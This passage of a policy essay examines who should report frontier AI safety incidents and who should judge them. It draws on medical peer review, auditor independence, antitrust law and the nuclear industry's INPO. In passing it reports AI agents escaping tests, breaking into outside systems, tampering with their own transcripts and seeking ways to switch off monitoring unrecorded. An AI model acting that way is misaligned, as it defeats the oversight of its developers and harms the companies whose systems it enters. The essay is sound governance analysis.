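Private standards bodies can have the same problem. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. Approval failed by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to protect the steel makers from antitrust liability. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) quotes the Court's view that private safety standards can benefit competition if they are based on objective expert judgement and set through procedures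 that keep interested members from biasing them. An AI standards body would therefore need limits on voting as well as technically competent members.

### A surgeon reviewed by his competitors

Hospitals use peer review, in which doctors assess another doctor's care, to decide who may treat patients there. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) involved a surgeon, Timothy Patrick, who had declined a partnership in the Astoria Clinic in Oregon and opened a competing practice. The town had about 10,000 people and one hospital, and most of the hospital's medical staff belonged to the clinic.

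Doctors at a clinic refused to refer patients to Patrick, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peer Review Teams That Censure Doctors Can Be Sued for Damages*. One of the clinic's partners complained about his care of a patient, and another chaired the state committee that investigated. The state board reprimanded Patrick but withdrew the reprimand after he challenged it in court.

In 1981, another clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to practise there. The partner who had made the earlier complaint chaired the five-member hearing committee. Its members refused to answer Patrick's questions about their possible bias, and he resigned before they decided.

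A jury awarded Patrick $650,000 on his antitrust claims, which the trial court tripled. An appeals court threw out the award, but the Supreme Court restored it because Oregon had not actively supervised the hospital's decisions. Patrick's competitors may have had real concerns about his patients, but nobody could safely rely on the hearing's conclusion once the complainant chaired it.

### What Congress did about peer review

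Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986, while Patrick's case was still in the courts. Besides protecting people who give information to a peer review, the Act protects the reviewers and the hospital from most damages claims, including antitrust claims, if they meet four conditions:

1. They reasonably believed that the action would further good health care.
2. They made a reasonable effort to find the facts.
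3. They gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or another fair procedure.
4. They reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

The Act describes a hearing that automatically satisfies the third condition. The hospital can use an arbitrator whom both sides accept, or appoint a hearing officer or panel "not in direct economic competition with the physician involved". A hospital that uses a different procedure can still argue that it was fair, so the rule is not a ban on competitors, though people often treat it as one. The rule also doesn't stop a competitor from making the complaint or giving evidence.

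The Act does not define direct economic competition. Two heart surgeons in the same town compete directly, while a heart surgeon and a skin specialist may only refer patients to each other. A hospital can usually find a doctor from another specialty or city to hear a case. But AI developers compete worldwide, so a judge from a developer in another country would still be a competitor.

It is hard to tell how much the rule has protected doctors from biased hearings, because the Act also makes lawsuits difficult to win. Courts presume that reviewers met the four conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. Lawrence Poliner, a heart specialist in Dallas, won a jury verdict of more than $360 million after his hospital restricted his practice. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 2008, partly because the conditions concern what reviewers could reasonably believe, so evidence of their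 bad motives was irrelevant.

Doctors call a peer review a "sham" if its real purpose is to remove a competitor or a critic. In *Summit Health v. Pinhas* (1991), an eye surgeon alleged that his hospital's requirement to use a second surgeon would make him pay competitors about $60,000 a year. According to his complaint, the hospital offered him a contract that paid him for work it would never ask him to do and, when he refused to sign, began a peer review and expelled him. The U.S. Supreme Court let his antitrust case continue without deciding whether his allegations were true.

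The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a conservative doctors' group, argues that sham peer reviews are common. The American Medical Association concluded in the late 2000s that proven cases were rare. Neither position rests on a reliable count. A careless doctor has an incentive to call the review a sham, but the small number of proven cases is weak evidence that sham reviews are rare, because courts treat motive as irrelevant and many states keep peer review records confidential.

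Peer review can be unfair to a few doctors, and hospitals may also discipline too few. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported in 2009 that nearly half of American hospitals had never reported a restriction on a doctor's practice to the national database created under the 1986 Act. Some hospitals may have avoided reporting by keeping suspensions to 30 days or less.

### A panel of five developers

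Suppose a law gives each of five AI developers, A to E, a seat on a panel that decides whether a reported incident happened. A reports B, and both withdraw, leaving C, D and E on the panel.

If the panel's finding leads to a suspension and $100 million of B's business is split equally among the other four, each gains $25 million. The accuser and the accused withdraw from the panel, but the remaining judges still gain $75 million in total.

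Now suppose that B is innocent. An unbiased expert would misread the evidence and vote against B 20 percent of the time, while a rival who expects to gain would do so 40 percent of the time. If three people vote independently and the majority decides, the results are:

| Rivals on the panel | Unbiased experts | Chance of a wrong finding against B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 26% |
| 1 | 2 | 17% |
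| 0 | 3 | 10% |

These percentages are invented, and real panel members influence one another. But the example shows that adding one outsider helps less than it might appear to, because two rivals can still outvote that person.

The bias can also favour B. If a finding against B would lead to new rules that cost every developer $30 million, C, D and E would each lose $5 million overall, so they would have a reason to clear B even if the incident was real. They might also be lenient with B because they expect to need similar treatment later.

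Developers could also game a strict disqualification rule. If any dispute with a panel member were enough to remove that member, B could file reports about C, D and E and leave nobody to judge its case. American judges generally do not have to step aside when a party sues them during a case, because parties could otherwise remove any judge they disliked. An AI law should likewise ignore conflicts that a developer creates after a report arrives.

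### Ways to replace conflicted judges

Outside members can remove the main conflict of interest if they hold enough votes. The Texas Optometry Board's *About the Board* lists six practising optometrists and three members of the public. The public members may ask questions that insiders would avoid, but the optometrists could still outvote them two to one. For AI incidents, people with no financial interest in any frontier developer should hold all the votes in an individual case, or at least a majority.

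**Industry advisers** can supply knowledge without deciding the result. An engineer from C could explain in writing how an agent might have bypassed B's controls, and B could answer before the panel decides. The engineer should not attend the deliberations, because a respected adviser could sway non-specialists as much as a voting member could. The panel should also keep its questions general enough to protect B's secrets, for example by asking how a type of sandbox works without showing C the design of B's.

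The **rule of necessity** allows conflicted judges to decide a case if nobody else has the power to. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court used it to rule on federal judges' pay, because every judge who could have heard the case had an interest in the outcome. *Brinkley v. Hassig* (1936) concerned a physician whose conduct was so notorious that the whole medical board had heard of it. The appeals court reasoned that a doctor should not be able to keep his licence by committing an offence shocking enough to prejudice every board member.

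The Texas optometry board also argued necessity, but the court rejected the argument because the board had staff who could have investigated Rogers. The argument would be even weaker for a new AI panel, since legislators can foresee the conflict and appoint substitutes before the first report arrives. They could allow necessity only in the rare case where every substitute also has a conflict.

There may be no time to assemble a panel while an agent is still attacking other companies' computers. A government official should be able to order a temporary restriction based on the available evidence, then pass the case to judges who have no conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would similarly let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to justify the order at an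 expedited hearing.

### Auditors chosen by the developer

Independent evaluators are plausible judges because they understand AI models and don't sell competing ones, but many depend on developers for income or access. Irregular had four developers as clients when it discovered their models had escaped from its tests. If an agency had asked Irregular to decide who was responsible, the company would have had to judge both its clients and its own test environment.

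Unlike a competitor, which may be biased against a developer, an auditor will often be biased in favour of the developer it audits. The concern in *Caperton* applies if a developer selects the firm that will judge it. By contrast, in *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Medicare hearings run by officers appointed by private insurers. It presumed that the officers were unbiased unless someone showed a conflict of interest or another specific reason for disqualification. The insurers paid the disputed claims with government money, so they had no obvious reason to want a claim to fail. An AI auditor has a weaker claim to be presumed unbiased if it could lose a contract after an unfavourable finding.

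An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers. The Attorney General would have considered each organisation's independence from the AI industry, and could have revoked its designation if a later change compromised that independence. Considering independence from the whole industry is useful because an auditor with no link to the developer it is judging may still earn most of its income from one of that developer's competitors.

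The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have annual independent audits, and the very largest to retain licensed verification organisations for continuing assessment. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the developers. The verifiers would have 72 hours to refer certain dangers to the government, which could then suspend their client's model. Only about five companies would need a verifier, so losing one client could be very costly for a verifier.

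Licensing can remove incompetent verifiers, but it does not stop developers from preferring lenient ones. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements.

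Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of random assignment. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an AI agent's behaviour. Still, an AI agency could copy the main features by charging developers a levy, assigning auditors itself and having a second firm repeat some of the auditors' work.

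The White House's Super Intelligence Force is considering another arrangement. According to MeriTalk, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested in October 2026 that outside auditors might report to companies' boards while government officials could still verify compliance. A board needs audit findings to fix its company's problems, but it should not be the only recipient of findings about an incident a competitor reported, because directors have a duty to protect their company's interests.

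### Officials and agencies with conflicts

Government officials can have conflicts of interest too. Federal law makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to work on a particular case that affects their own financial interests or those of their spouse, their minor children, or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Regulations have long let employees work on a case despite owning publicly traded shares worth up to $15,000 in companies that are parties to it, or up to $25,000 in other companies it affects.

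The second limit is important for peer reports because an official judging B might own shares in C, which would gain from B's suspension. Since there are so few developers, an official who decides these cases should own no shares in any of them. The exemption already excludes shares in companies that have not gone public.

Hopes of a future job are harder to regulate, because an official may treat a possible employer gently long before any negotiation begins. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Celia Ford, Transformer newsletter, 2026) describes AI companies recruiting prominent outside experts and a former White House adviser. Median salaries for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

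A federal official can leave for a job at a developer, but can never represent it before the government on a specific case they personally handled. A law could forbid people who judge peer reports from joining either company in the case for a year or two. A longer or industry-wide ban would further reduce conflicts of interest, but could deter people who expect to return to AI research from serving as judges.

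Sometimes a whole agency has a conflict of interest. In 2026, National Security Agency (NSA) analysts tested Anthropic's Mythos model and reportedly lost access to it during a dispute between the company and the White House. The NSA is also one of the three agencies that developers can share incident information with under the voluntary federal guidance. An agency may hesitate to support suspending a model it depends on, or be too ready to support the suspension if it is in a dispute with the developer.

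Removing an official who owns shares would not solve this, because the agency itself would still have an interest. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a mayor could not fairly try traffic cases when the fines supplied much of his town's budget, even though he did not keep the money. Similarly, an official responsible for buying or using B's models should not decide a report about B. A separate agency could decide instead and ask the customer agency for evidence, including how a suspension would affect its work.

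### The shortage of independent experts

Strict rules may exclude most of the people who understand the technology, because many leading researchers work for developers, own equity in them or hope to join them. In the dental case, North Carolina similarly argued that antitrust liability would discourage professionals from serving on state boards. The Court answered that states could pay for board members' legal defence and preserve immunity by supervising the boards properly.

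Expertise is worth protecting, but it does not always outweigh bias. Suppose outsiders who know less about AI would each vote against an innocent B 30 percent of the time, instead of the 20 percent assumed for unbiased experts. Three outsiders would wrongly find against B in 22 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for three expert rivals. The outsiders would do as badly as the rivals only if each had an error rate of 40 percent.

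The comparison could come out differently if B had really caused an incident. Outsiders might accept a misleading technical explanation that a rival would see through. This is the best reason to keep competitors involved as witnesses and advisers, and to give the panel its own technical staff.

The rules can also distinguish between kinds of connection to the industry. A current employee or shareholder of any frontier developer should not vote. A former employee with no remaining equity could serve after perhaps two years, except in cases about their old employer. An academic who once received free access to a model could disclose that and still serve, unless the access came from a company in the case or was essential to their current research.

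A legislature could build a pool of eligible judges before anyone files a report, pay them well for occasional work, and select three at random for each case. Security engineers from banks, aviation investigators and retired AI researchers could serve. If someone objects to a member, an official other than that member should rule on the objection, because people are poor judges of their own conflicts of interest. If too few candidates qualified, the agency could relax the waiting period for former employees before it let current competitors vote.

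## Who should carry the duty

Even an impartial panel can only judge incidents that somebody reports. A legislature could require developers to report their rivals' safety incidents to the government. It could instead require reports from evaluators, security testers and cloud providers, and make reporting voluntary for rivals. Or developers could report to an industry body that shares the lessons with its members.

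### A duty on rivals

No AI law yet requires a developer to report a rival, but one draft could be read to do so. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give a developer seven days to report once it knew or reasonably believed that certain activity had occurred "related to a covered model". The activity includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight or deceive its evaluators. The state laws limit the duty to a developer's own models, but this clause, read alone, could also cover a rival's, though its drafters may not have intended that.

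The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report only their own incidents, within 72 hours, but it would also open a confidential reporting channel to any frontier developer or member of the public. Its definition of a critical safety incident is wider than those in state laws, because it includes a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, so a rival that knew about it could have reported it through this channel.

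The best argument for requiring rivals to report is that they sometimes see what nobody else does. A developer's logs record the requests that other companies' agents send to its models, and its engineers may recognise a dangerous one that an official would miss. A duty would also let the developer say that it had to report if the rival asks why it did. The argument is weaker if the developer has only heard a rumour from a supplier or a new employee, because somebody else then has better evidence.

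### A duty on evaluators and suppliers

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to report certain risks. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the report. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

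The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The risk would also have to meet the state laws' casualty or damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that this is an early, private draft that would override some state laws on incident reporting.

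As reported, the clause has a weak deadline. An evaluator that found the danger in the second week of a ten-week assessment could apparently wait eight weeks and still comply. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by starting its 72-hour deadline when the verifier determines that the risk exists. It would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. But that immunity apparently would not stop a client from suing over a mistaken referral, since no catastrophe would have happened.

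Neither bill would clearly have required Irregular to report the break-ins by models from four developers. The known damage was far below these thresholds, and Irregular, a security tester, may not have been a registered evaluator. To cover such cases, a duty would have to apply when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a real system outside its test, rather than when the tester predicts a disaster.

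The best argument for a duty on evaluators and testers is that they often have direct evidence and serve several developers, so they can spot a shared cause. They also have less to gain than a rival from a false accusation. Cloud providers are less suitable because, although they know who rents their computers and receive complaints about misuse, they usually can't see what a customer's agents are trying to do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so a duty on cloud providers would partly fall on rivals.

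### What OpenAI allowed METR to see

An evaluator can report only what it has been able to examine. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which resulted in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data.

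OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The Indian Express describes the scope as a single week, probably because nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for understanding how serious the incident was.

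OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Its need for future access created more pressure. In a footnote, METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders again. These concerns influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its findings.

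METR's dependence on OpenAI didn't prevent serious criticism. The findings included agents' attempts to tamper with their own transcripts. But OpenAI decided which parts of the incident the team could investigate, and a 72-hour reporting duty would not have changed that. The FRONTIER Act would help by giving verifiers a right to access unredacted records, staff and systems, and by requiring them to describe any limits on their access.

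The investigation also shows why an early report needs room for correction. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told The Indian Express that the team's view changed substantially over the six days, and that until the last day it did not know important facts about how the agents organised themselves. The team had used AI to read the transcripts, and its chief scientist found that the AI analysis accepted the agents' explanations too readily. An evaluator should be able to send a short warning within 72 hours and correct it later without a penalty for honest mistakes.

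### An industry body

The Frontier Model Forum already gives developers a place to exchange warnings. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. These capabilities include offensive hacking and model autonomy, so a member could probably use the agreement to report an escaped agent.

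Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their monitoring, evaluations and incident response plans. The published list does not include reporting another member to a regulator. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its account gives no examples that outsiders could check.

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum separates voluntary sharing from mandatory reporting. Companies share information continually and in every direction, often before anything has gone wrong, whereas they file an incident report with an authority after a specific event. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties. This is plausible, though it also suits companies that would prefer fewer duties.

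*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell both the government and one another about risks, incidents and near misses. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details about how developers build and deploy their models. To discourage free-riding, a developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. A company could still qualify by contributing trivial information, so someone would have to judge whether contributions were useful.

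The best argument for an industry body is that it can spread a warning without first proving who was at fault. All four developers in the Irregular case belong to the Forum. It isn't public whether they compared their cases there, but doing so could have revealed the common supplier well before journalists did.

### Why the nuclear operators' institute worked

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a US nuclear industry body, has much more power over its members. Utilities founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and operators had misread the signs. The same valve failure and misreading had occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

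INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using its own staff and engineers borrowed from other utilities. It rates the plants but does not publish the ratings. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO showed the ratings to the assembled chief executives, so each could see how the others' plants compared.

Rees's title refers to the belief that an accident at one nuclear plant could ruin the whole industry. Federal law adds to this shared risk by making reactor owners help pay for one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds the insurance on the plant involved, every owner can owe more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers share some political risk, but action against one can also help the others. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June 2026, and competitors could benefit from their absence.

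Most utilities also had regional monopolies when they founded INPO. They could not take customers from a utility whose plant they criticised, and they had few commercial secrets to protect from visiting engineers. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods closely. But INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so a lack of rivalry may matter more for starting such a body than for keeping it going.

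The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges well-rated plants less, so a poor rating costs a utility money. AI developers have no comparable insurer. Suppose five of them had to split $1 billion of damage equally, at $200 million each. In the earlier reporting model, filing a report cost the company a net $9 million. If staying silent raised the chance of such a disaster by five percentage points, it would add $10 million to the company's expected costs, making reporting $1 million cheaper than silence.

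INPO also relied on a regulator that could close plants. For years INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the owner to fix it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors to act, and the owner's two most senior executives left. Inspections by colleagues can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

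### What competitors may tell each other

An AI version of INPO would bring together a few powerful competitors, which would create antitrust problems that utilities with regional monopolies largely avoided. O'Keefe discusses *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to create a general exception for dangerous products. If developers agreed to delay their next models until a rival had fixed its controls, they could not defend the agreement merely by arguing that competition is unsafe.

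Exchanging information is usually less risky than agreeing on what to do. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had phoned one another to check what prices each was offering customers. The Supreme Court said such exchanges do not always harm competition, and that courts should consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. Exchanging current prices is especially dangerous, and having few sellers in the market adds to the risk.

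Developers could explain how an agent escaped and how to stop it, but they should leave out prices, customers, computing capacity and release dates. Safety details and commercial details can be hard to separate. If a developer tells the others it has paused training until March, they can also roughly estimate when its next model will appear. Staff at the body that sends the warning could remove such details first.

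Each company must also decide for itself how to respond. If all four of Irregular's clients had agreed to stop hiring it, they might have committed an illegal boycott, even if each had a good reason to do so. Reporting to the government carries less antitrust risk, because the law generally protects requests for official action unless they are a sham. Congress could give safety warnings a narrow antitrust exemption, like the existing one for cyber threat indicators, without allowing developers to coordinate their prices or releases.

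### One case under each design

Suppose company A sells online access to its model. Over three nights, AI agents use 60 accounts to ask the model how to switch off a monitoring program without leaving a record. The requests mention an internal system that one of A's engineers recognises from an earlier job at company B, another AI developer. They come from computers that B appears to rent from a cloud provider. The agents have harmed nobody so far, and A can't tell whether they have exceeded their limits or B's researchers are running a test.

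| | Rivals must report | Evaluators and suppliers must report | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 72 hours, if the law copies existing deadlines | Slow unless A complains to the cloud provider | Possibly overnight |
| Likelihood of a report | High if the law lists this event and enforces the duty | Low unless A speaks up | Fairly high if members trust the body |
| Exposure to retaliation | High for A | Lower for A, but the provider may lose B's business | Moderate for A |
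| Room for gaming | A may exaggerate | The provider may ignore weak signs | Members may share trivia or keep serious cases from the government |
| Who judges | A government panel | A government panel, after the provider has screened the facts | Nobody with power over B |

If rivals have a duty to report, A can send its logs to the government without first working out whether B's agents have escaped. An official can then order B to preserve its records and ask it for an explanation. But B can look up which outside services the agents contacted. If they contacted only A's, keeping A's name confidential won't protect A.

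If only evaluators and suppliers must report, whether the government learns of an incident depends on chance. B's evaluator may have finished its tests weeks ago. The cloud provider probably sees ordinary encrypted traffic until A complains about misuse. That complaint could start the provider's reporting deadline, and the case could reach the government without A filing a report. But the provider may prefer to accept B's explanation and keep a valuable customer, so the law should also cover credible complaints the provider receives.

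An industry body could remove A's name from the report and warn every developer the next morning. Other developers might find similar requests in their own logs, which would be more useful than a private investigation of B alone. B would get the warning too, and could either stop the agents or delete the evidence and say nothing. If B's own reporting duty did not cover the event, the government might never hear of it.

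The fastest response would be for A to phone B. A law should permit this under any of the designs, but the call should not replace a required report. If the agents are still running, stopping them is worth the risk that B will destroy evidence.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Recusal, which is meant to keep the panel fair, can reveal who filed a confidential report. If developer A had a seat on the panel and withdrew from developer B's case, B would have a strong clue that A had reported it. Keeping current developers off the panel would prevent both the bias and the breach of confidentiality.

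Protection against retaliation creates a similar conflict. To keep its access to B's model under the continued-supply rule, A would have to show that it had filed a report. The agency could keep the report secret unless B cut A off and A asked for protection. B would then learn that A had filed it, but A would have chosen to reveal this.

A duty on rivals could also discourage voluntary sharing. If B told an industry body that its agent had escaped, every other member would have to report it, so B might say nothing next time. The law could exempt information that a company learned only through the body, but it should still cover what A had already found in its own logs. Otherwise, A could escape the duty by sending its evidence to the body first.

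Requiring evidence can slow down a warning, so companies need a way to add their logs later. The FRONTIER Act would let reporters amend what they file.

### Whether self-reporting is enough

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to systematically record misbehaviour by their agents and have the most serious cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers. This would not rely on rivals. GovAI's recommendations are similar. The argument for this approach is that the developer has the best records, and an outside investigator can check whether its account is honest. Requiring rivals to report would add gaming and retaliation but reveal few extra incidents.

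An invented example shows how few reports a duty on rivals might add. Suppose developers report 60 of every 100 incidents themselves. Of the other 40, evaluators and cloud providers know about 15, and rivals know about a different five. If a duty raises the share of these known incidents that each group reports from 20 to 80 percent, evaluators and cloud providers report nine more and rivals report three more. Better monitoring that raised self-reports from 60 to 75 would add 15.

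Self-reporting is weak because a developer may not notice an incident or may decide that it doesn't qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's duty applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says the main model in the attack never was. A duty on rivals would have the same gap if it used the same definition. The three extra reports could still be valuable, particularly if the developer had concealed those incidents.

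Independent investigation also has to be possible without the developer's invitation. OpenAI deserves credit for giving METR access and for hiring the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, as its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains, but it chose the investigators and their terms. One reader of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted the law to require access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence, and it publishes its own conclusions. Airlines and manufacturers can contribute expertise, but they don't control the report.

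If a government body had similar powers over serious AI incidents, the case for a broad duty on rivals would be weak. A narrow duty could still be worthwhile for listed events that a company sees on its own systems, such as an unauthorised agent breaking in or seeking help to disable its monitors. The company would have to preserve its logs and hand them to someone with the power to compare them with the competitor's. It would not have to investigate the competitor or pass on gossip.
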